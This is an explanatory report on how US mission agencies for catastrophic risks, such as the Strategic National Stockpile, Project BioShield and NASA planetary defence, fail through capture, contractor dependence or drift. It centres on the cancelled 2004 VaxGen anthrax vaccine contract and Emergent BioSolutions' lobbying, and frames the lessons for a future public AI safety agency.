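# How agencies for catastrophic risks fail: capture, contractor dependence and drift, and what this means for a public AI safety agency

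## What are these agencies, and what do capture, contractor dependence and drift mean?

A mission agency is a public body that a government sets up to reach a stated goal, rather than mainly to write or enforce rules. Some mission agencies guard against rare, very large disasters, such as a smallpox attack or an asteroid strike. The United States runs several of these, and over the past two decades critics have accused them of capture (buying what suited a supplier), contractor dependence (relying on firms that could not deliver) or drift (moving away from the job Congress gave them). People often use these terms loosely, but the failures have different causes, and a remedy for one may not fix the others. The distinction now also matters for AI, because governments have begun to set up public bodies that test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities.

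### Four bodies and their budgets

Three of the bodies deal with medical emergencies. The Strategic National Stockpile ("the stockpile") is the US government's emergency reserve of medical supplies. It dates from 1999, and ASPR, the preparedness office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), now runs it. It includes medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs or devices for use in a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear emergency.

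Project BioShield is a purchasing programme that helps to fill the stockpile. Congress created it in 2004, after the terrorist attacks of 2001, to encourage companies to develop products that might otherwise have no customer. The Congressional Research Service's June 2007 briefing, *Project BioShield*, explains that HHS can sign a contract for a product still in development, up to eight years before it expects delivery, and promise to buy a set quantity at a set price. HHS pays once the product meets the requirements and reaches the stockpile. If the firm misses the deadline, HHS can cancel the contract and owe nothing. The guarantee removes market risk (the chance that nobody will buy a successful product) but leaves the firm with development risk (the chance that the product will fail). Congress set aside $5.593 billion in advance for the ten years from fiscal 2004, an average of about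 $560 million a year.

Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) within HHS by law in December 2006, partly because of widespread criticism of HHS's handling of BioShield. BARDA pays directly for the later stages of development, before a product is ready for a BioShield contract. The same law let HHS pay out up to half of a BioShield contract at milestones.

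NASA's planetary defence office is much smaller. NASA set it up in January 2016 to find and track near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's, and to study how to deal with one on a collision course. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), one full-time civil servant oversaw the office in May 2025, helped by one contractor. The programme that pays observatories to search the sky had $41 million for fiscal 2025. Most planetary defence money goes into one new space telescope, NEO Surveyor. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304.2 million for planetary defence, including $266.3 million for the telescope. Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

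### Why it is hard to tell whether such an agency works

A fire service is tested every week, but an agency that holds vaccine against a smallpox attack may never face one. If the chance of an attack were 1 percent a year, to use an invented figure, the chance of twenty years without one would be 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82 percent. At 5 percent a year, it would still be 36 percent. Throughout those years, the visible result would be the same whether the stored vaccine was good or spoiled. A long period without an attack is therefore weak evidence that the threat is small and no evidence that the agency could have responded.

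Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a study of how American regulators came to favour the banks, warns that bad outcomes do not prove bad policy, because a policy only changes the odds. He compares this to a football team that gambles on a short play and fails, though the gamble may still have been the right call. By the same argument, an agency's policy may be bad even if no disaster has happened, and agencies for rare disasters have very few outcomes to judge them by.

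The asteroid survey avoids part of this problem. Astronomers can estimate how many large objects there are and count how many they have found. In April 2025, the NASA Office of Inspector General put the share found at about 45 percent for objects at least 140 metres across. Near misses are also frequent enough to learn from. An asteroid between 50 and 200 metres wide passed inside the Moon's orbit in June 2020, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards. Biodefence has no comparable count and few observable near misses, so an assessment of the stockpile has to rely far more on documents such as plans, contracts and audits.

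Those documents have gaps. Officials have a sensible reason to keep parts of an inventory secret, since a full list would show an attacker what is missing, but the secrecy also stops outsiders from checking purchases against threats. Auditors also have trouble telling whether the government overpaid. The state is often the only buyer of a countermeasure, which is why BioShield's guarantee exists. Where there is also only one seller, the market is a bilateral monopoly, so the price depends on bargaining and there is no ordinary market price to compare it with.

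Accusations of capture, contractor dependence or drift are therefore easy to make and hard to refute, so the definitions matter more than they would for an agency whose results anyone can see.

### Capture

University of Chicago economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its modern form in 1971. He argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Its readers supplied that label.

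Stigler listed what firms want from the state: cash subsidies, barriers against new rivals, action against substitute products (butter makers want less margarine) and help with fixing prices. He thought industries seldom press for cash because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. Asking for money is worthwhile only when there is an acceptable way to limit who receives it. His reasoning also applies to emergency stockpiles, though he was not writing about them. When only one company holds a licence for a vaccine that the government wants, there is only one possible recipient, so the company has good reason to seek money directly.

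Looking back after fifty years, Sam Peltzman, Stigler's student and later colleague, called the captured regulator of 1971 "overstated but highly provocative", in an essay excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Stigler's argument is weakest where it infers the purpose of a rule from its effects. He compared the limits that American states put on truck weights in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks. The pattern fits his theory that organised interests shaped the rules. But the economist Roger Noll warned that a search for the winners is almost bound to succeed, because any policy leaves some people better off than others.

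Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote Noll's warning and try to raise the standard of proof. They define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore supply three things:

- an account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that someone else could show it to be wrong;
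- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, taken with that aim and effective enough to explain an appreciable part of the shift.

Proving capture takes more than showing that a firm had a motive and benefited. Carpenter and Moss compare the usual accusation to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim quarrel with his son, which is a reason to question the son but not to convict him. A policy that benefits industry may come from what they call bureaucratic drift, from coincidence or from mistakes, or it may simply be good policy. They accept that their rule will miss some real cases, but think that wrongly finding capture is far more common at present. Their nearest thing to a proven American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, as Stigler had noted, let no new trunk airline start up after 1938. Even there, they say,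 proof that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy remains elusive.

The test was built for regulators, so it needs some adjustment for agencies that mostly buy things. "Regulation" becomes policy in general, including what to buy and from whom, and the "regulated industry" becomes the suppliers. Carpenter and Moss allow this kind of substitution, saying that other interests, such as labour unions, could take industry's place in their definition. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) apply a similar definition to AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and they also hold that a policy failure without industry influence is not capture.

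For a mission agency, the account of the public interest can come from the law that created its task. Carpenter suggested this on ProMarket when he described capture as policy that special interests have shaped to advance industry's aims over the intent of the statute. This works well for asteroids, because Congress set a target of finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. It works badly for BioShield. Before HHS may spend the fund on a countermeasure, the Department of Homeland Security must determine that the agent poses a material threat to national security. The department had done so for thirteen agents by June 2007, but the Congressional Research Service points out that these determinations neither rank the agents nor set priorities for purchase. So if HHS spends heavily on anthrax and lightly on plague, a critic cannot tell from the statute alone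 whether it has strayed, and has to build the baseline from risk assessments and expert advice.

The third part of the test, industry action, is the hardest to apply to agencies that work partly in secret, because lobbying does not always leave a record. A finding of "not shown" on this part therefore means less for a stockpile than for an agency with open hearings and published comments, and it does not establish that industry played no part.

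Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no policy or a complete replacement, and weak when industry influence reduces the public benefit but leaves some. The right response depends on the degree, since an agency that overpays a supplier for a vaccine that works may be weakly captured and still well worth having. Capture can also reduce government activity when firms weaken a policy, for instance by getting an agency to enforce it feebly. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture.

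### Cultural capture

Officials may share an industry's outlook without anyone having paid them to. Kwak calls this cultural capture. He developed the idea to explain why the agencies that oversaw American banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 so often decided in the banks' favour. He doubted that self-interest fully explained these decisions, and the arguments for deregulation were at least plausible at the time. He proposed that regulators more readily accept positions from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks.

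The evidence for each of these tendencies comes largely from experiments. When researchers sorted participants into groups on trivial grounds, the participants gave more money to members of their own group and trusted them more. In market games, players with high status got better deals even when everyone could see that the status was random. Kwak acknowledges the gap between a laboratory game and a procurement office. His real-world evidence is suggestive: 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. This is the revolving door, the movement of people between an agency and the firms it buys from or oversees, and it means that people on one side have often worked for the other or later will. Kwak also tells of a bank executive who introduced himself to a visitor from the bank's regulator, thinking that the visitor came from the new consumer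 protection bureau. The visitor replied, "No, I'm one of you."

In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) looks back on the work and says the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology. His longer study concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. Carpenter and Moss take the concept seriously but hold it to the same standard of evidence as other capture, requiring that firms set out to shape officials' thinking for their own benefit and that the public lost by it. That seems right, at least if the word "capture" is to keep its meaning. Officials who believe in a supplier's product because they have examined the data closely are doing their job. Something has gone wrong if they believe in it because they have only ever met the supplier's scientists, but that may be closer to contractor dependence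 than to capture.

### Contractor dependence

An agency is dependent on a contractor when it cannot do its job without one particular outside firm, or when it cannot judge the work it buys without that firm.

Dependence for supply means that only one firm can make what the agency needs. An agency can detect it by asking what it could no longer do if the firm went bankrupt. Even an agency that protects its budget can be exposed. Under BioShield's original terms, HHS kept its money if a developer failed, but it had lost years and still had no vaccine.

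Dependence for expertise means that the agency's own staff cannot tell good work from bad. Kwak cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who explains that this can happen to people acting in good faith when an agency relies on information from the firms it deals with and lacks "the means or ability to review that information skeptically". The two kinds of dependence need different remedies, because a second factory does not help an agency that cannot evaluate either factory's product, and expert staff cannot manufacture doses themselves.

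Dependence makes capture easier because it leaves the agency without alternatives, so the agency finds it harder to refuse when the supplier presses for something. But an agency can be dependent without being captured. A sole supplier can behave impeccably for decades, and it need not be a business with something to gain. NASA's planetary defence office, for example, relies on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a federally funded centre that the California Institute of Technology runs, to compute the precise orbits of near-Earth objects.

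### Three kinds of drift

Drift is movement away from the purpose an agency was given, and political scientists have described three ways in which it comes about.

Bureaucratic drift comes from within the agency and can happen without any firm's involvement. Staff have their own preferences and habits, they know more about their work than legislators do, and over time they do what they think best or find easiest.

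Coalitional drift happens when a new political majority redirects an agency, sometimes without changing the law. *A Race for the Regs*, drawing on work by Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle, explains that the new majority can do this through oversight and appropriations, which may be easier than repeal. The agency can then depart from its founders' intentions even if its staff faithfully follow every instruction. Whether that is a failure is partly a political question, because voters are entitled to change their minds. A proposal alone is also not enough to cause this kind of drift. For fiscal 2026 the White House requested $3.9 billion for NASA's science programmes, but Congress enacted $7.25 billion, according to The Planetary Society, so the attempted change of direction mostly did not happen.

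In the last kind of drift, a policy's results change because nobody updates its rules or structures as conditions change. Galvin and Hacker use the term this way in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*. The standard example, which appears in *Litigating Policy Drift*, is a minimum wage fixed in dollars. Inflation lowers its real value every year while the text of the law stays the same. BioShield had the same problem on a small scale, because in 2003 Congress set its fund as a fixed dollar sum for the next ten years. Jacob Hacker, who did most to develop the idea, counts only this kind as drift. The other two kinds come from a separate literature on how legislators control agencies.

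Readers can tell the kinds of drift apart by looking for the decision that caused them. In bureaucratic drift, someone inside the agency made it. In coalitional drift, it appears in a budget or an instruction from new leadership. When rules have simply become outdated, there is no such decision, so the drift can go on for years before anyone notices.

### The rival explanations, and one purchase that fits them all

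Some agency failures can be explained without capture, contractor dependence or drift. The agency may have had too little money or been poorly run, Congress may have written a bad law, or officials may have honestly misjudged an uncertain threat.

These rival explanations may apply to the real cases, sometimes several at once. The NASA Office of Inspector General blames both limited funds and an inadequate management structure for the planetary defence office's difficulties. The original BioShield law gave developers no help with the risk of failure, and Congress amended it within three years, which suggests a flaw in the design. But other problems that the Congressional Research Service found in the programme seem more like ordinary disorder. The process for choosing countermeasures had changed several times since the programme began, and the contract figures HHS reported did not match the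 president's budget documents.

Suppose a health agency spends $300 million, most of its budget for the year, on one firm's vaccine against one disease, although its scientific advisers had wanted the money spread over four diseases. Some years later the doses expire unused. Each row below gives a different history behind this same purchase.

| Explanation | What lay behind the purchase | What an investigator would look for |
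|---|---|---|
| Capture | The firm lobbied the agency's leaders to overrule the advisers, and they did | A spending plan that changed after contacts with the firm |
| Cultural capture | The firm cultivated officials until its view of the threat seemed obvious to them | A deliberate campaign to shape opinion; few outside voices |
| Dependence for supply | Nobody else made a usable vaccine for any of the four diseases | Tenders with one bidder or none |
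| Dependence for expertise | Staff could not check the firm's claims about its product | The firm's figures in agency papers, with no independent test |
| Drift by the agency | Managers preferred a large, quick purchase that was easy to report | Internal targets that reward doses bought |
| Drift by new leaders | A new administration ordered the agency to put this disease first | Written instructions or budget changes after an election |
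| Drift through fixed rules | The official threat list was ten years old and nobody had revised it | An unchanged list beside changed intelligence |
| Too little money | $300 million could buy one finished vaccine but could not develop three more | Larger budget requests that Congress turned down |
| Badly written law | Congress let the agency pay only for finished products, and there was only one | The statute; similar results under different managers |
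| Honest uncertainty | Intelligence at the time pointed to this disease | Assessments from the time by people with no stake |
| Mismanagement | The agency missed its deadlines on the other three contracts and spent what was left | Late paperwork and no clear beneficiary |

An investigator who saw only the invoice and the expired doses could not tell which of these rows applied. The firm earned $300 million in all of them, so its profit is poor evidence for any one over the others.

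More than one row can be true of the same case, and some can cause others. A firm may have lobbied for the law that allows payment only for finished products, in which case the bad law is a product of capture. A new administration's priorities may cause a shortage of money. Officials may depend so heavily on one company's scientists for expertise that the company doesn't need to lobby. In such cases, it is useful to ask whether the agency would have bought the same thing if the firm had made no effort to influence it. If it would have, because no other product existed or the law left no other choice, then the firm's lobbying did not cause the purchase, even if the lobbying was unattractive and well documented.

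## Why did Project BioShield's first large contract fail?

In November 2004 HHS signed the first contract under Project BioShield, which was also the largest of the programme's early years. HHS agreed to pay VaxGen, a small Californian biotechnology firm, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. Two years later it cancelled the contract without having received a dose. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, investigated the case. Its report, *Project Bioshield* (2007), includes HHS's objections and GAO's replies.

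### How the purchase mechanism worked

The 2004 Act required several steps before the government could buy a countermeasure, as the Congressional Research Service set out in 2007. The Department of Homeland Security first had to declare an agent, such as anthrax, a material threat. HHS then estimated the harm an attack would do, checked whether an effective countermeasure already existed, and decided how many doses it wanted and what they had to achieve. Next, the heads of the two departments jointly recommended a purchase, and the White House approved it. Only then could HHS invite proposals and sign a contract, and BioShield paid nothing until the company delivered.

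Congress had set aside the money in October 2003, nine months before it passed the Act, but released it in stages: up to $890 million in fiscal 2004, up to $3.418 billion by the end of fiscal 2008, and the rest from 2009. The Act then limited the fund to purchases. Earlier in 2004, HHS had used $50 million of it to process horse blood and set up horse farms for a botulism antitoxin, which the Congressional Research Service thought the Act would probably have prohibited. The main exception to payment on delivery let HHS advance up to 10 percent of a contract's value if the Secretary thought the programme's success required it.

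Large drug companies had little interest in such products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014), industry representatives blamed the lack of a commercial market, since the diseases were too rare to justify investing hundreds of millions of dollars in treatments. The Act provided a buyer, but the sums were still unattractive. The FDA, which licenses drugs and vaccines in the United States, estimated that developing a vaccine costs between $500 million and $1.2 billion and takes up to 15 years. One industry group estimated that more than half of all drugs fail in their last eight years of development. At even odds, a promise of $877.5 million is worth about $440 million before costs, and the company has to wait for the money.

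A firm with profitable drugs would usually do better to keep working on them. A small firm with no other product had much more reason to bid, but less money to fall back on if the work went badly. The companies that won BioShield's early contracts, among them VaxGen, Emergent BioSolutions, Cangene and Human Genome Sciences, were mostly small or specialised. So the payment terms seem to have selected for the firms least able to bear the risk those terms imposed.

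### The VaxGen contract

The United States already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, which Emergent makes. It dates from 1970, and at the time it took six doses over 18 months and then a yearly booster. After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which made 22 people ill and killed five, officials wanted a vaccine that worked in three doses or fewer. In 2002 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, judged BioThrax safe and effective but "far from optimal", and supported work on a new vaccine. The leading idea was to use genetic engineering to make a single purified protein, protective antigen, that triggers the immune response.

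The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) hired two companies to develop this vaccine, VaxGen and a British firm, Avecia. It chose two because vaccine candidates often fail, and it reimbursed their costs because nobody could predict them. VaxGen's second NIAID contract, signed in autumn 2003, covered phase 2 trials to determine the dose and tests of whether the vaccine stayed potent in storage. It was due to run until October 2006.

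HHS's preparedness office, now ASPR, did not wait for the results. Its purchase contract of 4 November 2004 set a price of $11.70 a dose and would have covered 25 million people at three doses each. VaxGen had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years. The whole order was due within three years, according to The Pink Sheet's *Anthrax Vaccine Is HHS' First Contract Award Under Project BioShield*, a trade press report.

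The vaccine, which was meant for a stockpile, proved unstable in storage. HHS later added that the results of a 2004 phase 2 trial could not be interpreted. In May 2006 HHS delayed the delivery dates by two years according to GAO, or three by its own account. On 3 November 2006 the FDA imposed a clinical hold, an order that stops a trial, on VaxGen's next phase 2 study because the company's data did not show that the vaccine would remain stable enough. VaxGen therefore missed the contract milestone for starting that study. HHS terminated the contract in a letter dated 19 December 2006.

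VaxGen received nothing under the contract, and HHS had refused its request for the advance payment that the Act allowed. *Government scraps anthrax vaccine contract* (Palmer, 2006) reported that the company made no other product. VaxGen later sold the vaccine and all rights to it to Emergent (Technology Networks, *Emergent BioSolutions Acquires Advanced Recombinant Protective Antigen Anthrax Vaccine Candidate and Technology*), which had lobbied against VaxGen's contract.

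The government kept its $877.5 million but had no new vaccine after two years. Avecia could not step in quickly. Miller's *US cancels anthrax vaccine contract* quotes a specialist who said the company would need "several years at least" to supply a stockpile. In June 2014 BioShield was still relying on the old vaccine, BioThrax. HHS had by then committed about $700 million to 29 million doses, roughly $24 each, and the Congressional Research Service listed no newer anthrax vaccine among BioShield's purchases.

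The government's reputation as a customer also suffered. In May 2006, before the cancellation, GAO warned that trouble with this contract could affect how the biotechnology industry responded to later offers. By 2007, industry experts were telling GAO auditors that companies doubted whether the government could say clearly what it wanted to buy.

### An award made too early

GAO mainly criticized HHS for buying the vaccine before anyone knew whether it could be made. At the time of the award, VaxGen was at least a year from finishing its phase 2 trials and was still doing stability tests from its first NIAID contract. NIAID had extended that contract twice, and GAO thought HHS should have known from the extensions alone that the product was far from ready. NIAID officials told the auditors that the BioShield purchase had come too early.

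One HHS official put the vaccine's chance of success at the time of the award at 80 to 90 percent, while a senior VaxGen official put it at 10 to 15 percent. HHS had no objective way to choose between these estimates. It did not yet use Technology Readiness Levels, a scale the Defense Department and NASA use to rate a technology's maturity. When it later applied a version of the scale, it placed the vaccine at level 8, which industry experts took to mean five to eight more years of work and a 30 percent chance of success. HHS gave the vaccine the same rating when it cancelled the contract after two years of work.

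Hindsight may have skewed these percentages, because GAO did its interviews in the summer of 2007, after the contract had failed. VaxGen also had a motive to say that the task was always hopeless, and HHS points out that the company's 2004 plans projected success. But the experts' estimate of 30 percent is also far below HHS's figure, and they had no contract to defend.

HHS disputed the finding. It said that it had put four bidders through a rigorous technical evaluation, that companies answering an earlier inquiry had indicated that the timetable was achievable, and that the urgency after 2001 justified the risk. GAO replied that three years had passed since the attacks and that HHS officials had admitted they had no tools for judging maturity. HHS also said that the purchase had not displaced NIAID's funding for VaxGen's development work, but GAO concluded from the contracts and talks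 with NIAID that this funding largely stopped after the award. NIAID had cancelled several later milestones to free money for earlier ones that VaxGen was struggling to meet.

### A company that accepted the terms anyway

Industry experts told GAO that it was nearly impossible for any company to deliver the vaccine in two years when it had only just been through its first small safety trials. VaxGen never had more than 120 staff. It lacked specialists in stability and formulation, the areas where it ran into problems, and its chief scientific officer left during the critical trials. VaxGen could spare only a few scientists for work to which a large manufacturer might have assigned a whole department.

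VaxGen's officials said they had known the odds were poor and had counted on HHS to be flexible about the dates. HHS did allow that, but the price was fixed, so VaxGen or its investors had to pay for every extra test. GAO considers fixed-price contracts suitable when a firm can estimate its costs, and VaxGen could not.

Outside help might have changed the outcome. NIAID assembled a panel of experts on the stability problem, but NIAID and VaxGen disagree about what followed. NIAID says it offered to pay for experts to work with VaxGen and the company declined, while VaxGen says NIAID refused to fund the work that the panel recommended.

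### Requirements that nobody had settled

The contract required a vaccine that HHS could use in an emergency before the FDA had licensed it, but nobody had worked out how much evidence such use would require. The contract referred to "contingency use" under the rules for experimental drugs, a phrase that FDA officials told GAO they did not use.

The BioShield Act had created the emergency use authorisation, which relaxes the rules on written consent and reporting so that officials can treat millions of people quickly. Because many healthy people would receive the product, the FDA may want stronger proof of safety than it would for a few dying patients. The FDA published draft guidance in June 2005, seven months after HHS signed the contract. NIAID had assumed that a BioShield product needed to be about 30 percent of the way to a licence, but it read the guidance as describing one that was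 85 to 90 percent of the way there.

The intended use of the vaccine was also unclear. At a meeting in December 2005, VaxGen, HHS's preparedness office and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which then managed the stockpile, expected the next trial to produce data to support emergency use. The FDA saw the trial as preparation for a larger trial and a licence. The FDA had to consult the others before it could answer VaxGen's questions.

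Meanwhile HHS had begun buying BioThrax, the licensed vaccine, as a stopgap. The FDA told VaxGen in January 2006 that officials would use its new vaccine only after they had used up the BioThrax. VaxGen concluded that this raised the standard it had to meet.

HHS answered that a manufacturer is responsible for finding out what the FDA requires, and that VaxGen had not asked about emergency use until December 2005. It also denied that buying BioThrax had changed the evidence required, though it accepted that the purchase made the new vaccine less likely to be used. VaxGen can fairly be criticized for asking late, but that does not explain why HHS fixed a price and a two-year deadline for meeting a standard that did not yet exist. GAO similarly replied that if requirements were bound to change, HHS should have foreseen the effect on a fixed-price contract.

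### What happened to the recommendations

GAO recommended that HHS state the intended use and all critical requirements at the start of every future purchase. HHS agreed that this was important but said that nobody can know the exact regulatory requirements at the outset. It began requiring bidders to show that they had talked to the FDA. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented, noting that HHS had taken some steps but not enough.

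The other recommendations dealt with BioThrax already in the stockpile. Three batches worth more than $12 million had expired, and GAO estimated that more than $100 million worth would expire each year. GAO wanted HHS to share one inventory with the Defense Department, which vaccinates troops and could use doses before they expired. HHS put the possible saving at no more than $25 million a year. The two departments signed an agreement to share the inventory in March 2008, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

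GAO also recommended that HHS destroy the expired doses. In October 2007 HHS wrote that it had never planned to use expired products in an emergency. But GAO reports that HHS is keeping the expired vaccine in case it needs it, and lists the recommendation as not implemented.

### The 2006 reform and later purchases

The law that created BARDA took effect on the date of VaxGen's termination letter. Its development funding and milestone payments moved part of the development risk to the government. A company could now earn money by passing a trial, and HHS could learn more about a product before promising to buy it.

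The reform started slowly. HHS gave BARDA's new duties to the same office that had run BioShield. Congress appropriated nothing for BARDA in fiscal 2007 and instead transferred $99 million from the National Institutes of Health. Between fiscal 2009 and 2013, Congress moved $1.825 billion, about a third of BioShield's original $5.6 billion, from the purchase fund to advanced development. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of those involved still doubted in 2011 that the changes had improved matters enough.

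VaxGen's contract was one of five that HHS had signed by June 2007 for products still in development. A comparison of the Congressional Research Service's figures for 2007 and 2014 shows that the other four did much better.

| Product | Company | Contract value, June 2007 | Committed by June 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New anthrax vaccine | VaxGen | $877.5 million | Cancelled in 2006 |
| Anthrax treatment (raxibacumab) | Human Genome Sciences | $165.2 million | $530 million |
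| Anthrax immune globulin | Cangene | $143.8 million | $224 million |
| Botulism antitoxin | Cangene | $362.6 million | $476 million |
| Smallpox vaccine for vulnerable people | Bavarian Nordic | $500 million | $652 million |

HHS increased its commitment to each of the four surviving products. It had signed three of the four contracts in mid-2006, before milestone payments existed, so not every firm that accepted payment on delivery failed, though BARDA's money may have helped these firms later.

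By 2014 HHS had committed $3.3 billion to 12 countermeasures, though the government still had none for many of the threats it ranked highest. Congress provided $255 million for fiscal 2014. Annual funding later rose to $780 million in 2022, $820 million in 2023 and $825 million in both 2024 and 2025, according to the *FY2026 Appropriations Request* (2025) from the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry group.

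Project BioShield's output has also grown. In 2019, after fifteen years, BARDA counted 27 projects, 15 products in the stockpile and 10 FDA approvals. In July 2024 ASPR (2024) counted 39 products and more than $12 billion over twenty years. Three of the products already had approval when HHS bought them, and 22 of the other 36 (61 percent) had since gained it. The official tallies do not match. An undated ASPR page gives 29 projects, 23 products in the stockpile and 25 licensed or approved. Part of the difference may come from how officials count approvals, since one product can have several. In CSIS's *Twenty Years of Project BioShield*, Gary Disbrow of BARDA counted 26 approvals for 22 products, and some of the approvals were for use in children.

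BioShield's approval rate of 61 percent compares well with the industry estimate that more than half of drugs fail late in development. But the comparison somewhat overstates BioShield's success, because BARDA's development funding now screens out weak candidates before they reach a purchase contract. The rate will rise if some of the 14 unapproved products are approved.

### Capture, poor judgement or a fair bet?

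The case for capture by VaxGen is weak. Buying a new anthrax vaccine was in line with the Act and the Institute of Medicine's advice, so it is hard to see a shift away from the public interest. The terms were harsh on VaxGen, which ended with no payment and sold its product. HHS says its inspector general investigated the award and found it consistent with the law. GAO reports no pressure from VaxGen, but this is weak evidence because GAO was not looking for any. Emergent gained from the cancellation, but concerns about the vaccine's stability can explain the decision without Emergent's lobbying. The FDA stopped the trial because of stability data, and NIAID had been worried about stability for years.

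Contractor dependence explains the failure only in part. HHS relied on VaxGen's plans to judge whether VaxGen would succeed, which looks like dependence on a contractor for expertise. But NIAID had supervised work on the vaccine for two years and thought the purchase was premature. The government had the knowledge to judge the work, but the office that signed the contract did not act on it. That is closer to mismanagement, and hiring more scientists would not have fixed it unless the buyers had been required to listen to them.

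Congress is partly to blame for the contract's design because it wrote payment on delivery into the Act. HHS chose other damaging terms itself. The Act allowed up to eight years for delivery, but HHS demanded the first 25 million doses within two. HHS also refused to pay an advance of about $88 million, which the Act allowed on a contract of this size. It gave the whole order to one firm, although it later divided its purchase of anthrax treatments between two.

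The best defence of HHS is that BioShield existed to make early bets, and some early bets fail. The Congressional Research Service made this point in 2007, noting that the design left most of the development risk with the company. One cancelled contract does not show that the programme was a bad idea, and the four surviving contracts support this defence. It is less convincing as a justification for relying on one candidate. If each candidate had a 30 percent chance of success, two independent candidates would give a 51 percent chance of at least one vaccine. It would take five to pass 80 percent, the low end of what HHS's official expected from VaxGen alone. Candidates built on the same protein are not fully independent, so more than five would be needed.

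HHS had a second candidate because NIAID kept funding Avecia, but HHS placed no second order. It could have afforded one, because even with VaxGen's contract on its books, it would have had about $1 billion left to commit before the end of fiscal 2008.

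## How did one vaccine maker come to shape what the stockpile bought?

When HHS cancelled VaxGen's contract in December 2006, only one company, Emergent BioSolutions of Maryland, held an American licence for an anthrax vaccine. HHS had already ordered 10 million doses from Emergent, and between 2010 and 2018 the company's vaccine accounted for more than 40 percent of the stockpile's budget. Several officials wanted to buy less of it but gave way because nobody else could supply it. Emergent also lobbied hard, and critics usually blame the lobbying for the purchases. Judging its effect requires working out which purchases the government would have made without it.

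### One product and one customer

Emergent began in 1998 as BioPort, which paid the state of Michigan $25 million for the vaccine's licence and an ageing factory. It had one product, BioThrax, and one customer, the military, which had decided to vaccinate all its personnel. According to the Department of Defense, the Army ordered about 8.7 million doses in September 1998 for $29.4 million, or roughly $3.38 each.

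BioPort ran short of cash within a year. Its factory renovation was late, so it had little to sell, and GAO, in *Contract Management*, blamed an overly optimistic business plan. In July 1999, at BioPort's request, the Army raised the price from $4.36 to $10.64 a dose and cut the order from 7.6 million doses to 5.3 million, according to Pink Sheet's *BioPort*, a trade press report. (The report's contract totals work out to lower prices, about $3.38 and $9.40 a dose.) The Army also granted BioPort's request for money in advance, giving it $18.7 million, interest-free, to pay its creditors.

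The Defense Department wanted to keep BioPort solvent because its collapse could have interrupted or even ended the vaccination programme, as GAO explained in a second *Contract Management* report (2000). No other firm had a licence, so the company already had power over the price five years before Emergent's campaign against VaxGen, and before HHS had ordered any BioThrax for civilians. In October 2001, just after the anthrax letters, the price was about $11, and BioPort's chief executive, Robert Kramer, told a Senate hearing that it would probably rise, according to Pink Sheet's *BioPort Anthrax Vaccine Cost To DoD Could Increase, CEO Says* (2001).

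### The campaign against VaxGen

VaxGen's contract threatened this position. A Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in CIDRAP News's *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* (2007), found that Emergent responded by nearly tripling its spending on lobbyists in 2004. From then until June 2007, it paid 52 lobbyists a total of $5.29 million. VaxGen spent $720,000 on six, according to *Anthrax vaccine*, a Scientific American blog post by the physician Judy Stone, a critic of Emergent. Emergent's lobbyists included two former aides to Vice President Dick Cheney and Jerome Hauer, a former head of emergency preparedness at HHS. In 2003, while still in government, Hauer had called a genetically engineered vaccine a better long-term option than making more BioThrax.

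The lobbyists argued that civilians had no stockpiled vaccine, that VaxGen had not proved it could deliver one, and that Emergent might stop making BioThrax unless the government bought some for civilians. They turned out to be right about VaxGen.

The best evidence that the campaign hurt VaxGen concerns HHS's refusal to make the advance payment. Noreen Hynes, who headed the HHS office in charge of BioShield products, told the Los Angeles Times that she had asked permission to make the payment and that officials "at the highest level" had said no. VaxGen also needed time, because in spring 2005 it discovered that an aluminium additive meant to strengthen its vaccine was weakening it. According to the newspaper, officials who had once supported VaxGen stopped helping because of Emergent's lobbying. Philip Russell, a vaccine scientist who had backed VaxGen while at HHS, thought the company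 would probably have fixed the problem if HHS had given it a little longer.

GAO, by contrast, blamed HHS's contract and VaxGen's own decisions, and did not mention lobbying. Its auditors interviewed VaxGen's officials, who had a motive to blame their rival, but GAO reported no such accusation.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lobbying cannot explain why VaxGen's vaccine was unstable. HHS also extended VaxGen's deadlines in May 2006, well into the lobbying campaign, which suggests it had not yet turned against the company. Lobbying may explain the refused advance, and perhaps why HHS first ordered BioThrax as early as May 2005, six months after signing with VaxGen. But HHS might have bought BioThrax without any lobbying, because it was the only licensed vaccine available while the department waited for a better one. HHS said it cancelled VaxGen's contract for poor performance,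 and Emergent said its lobbying had served the national interest.

In September 2007 HHS gave Emergent a $400 million contract for another 18.75 million doses, about $21 each.

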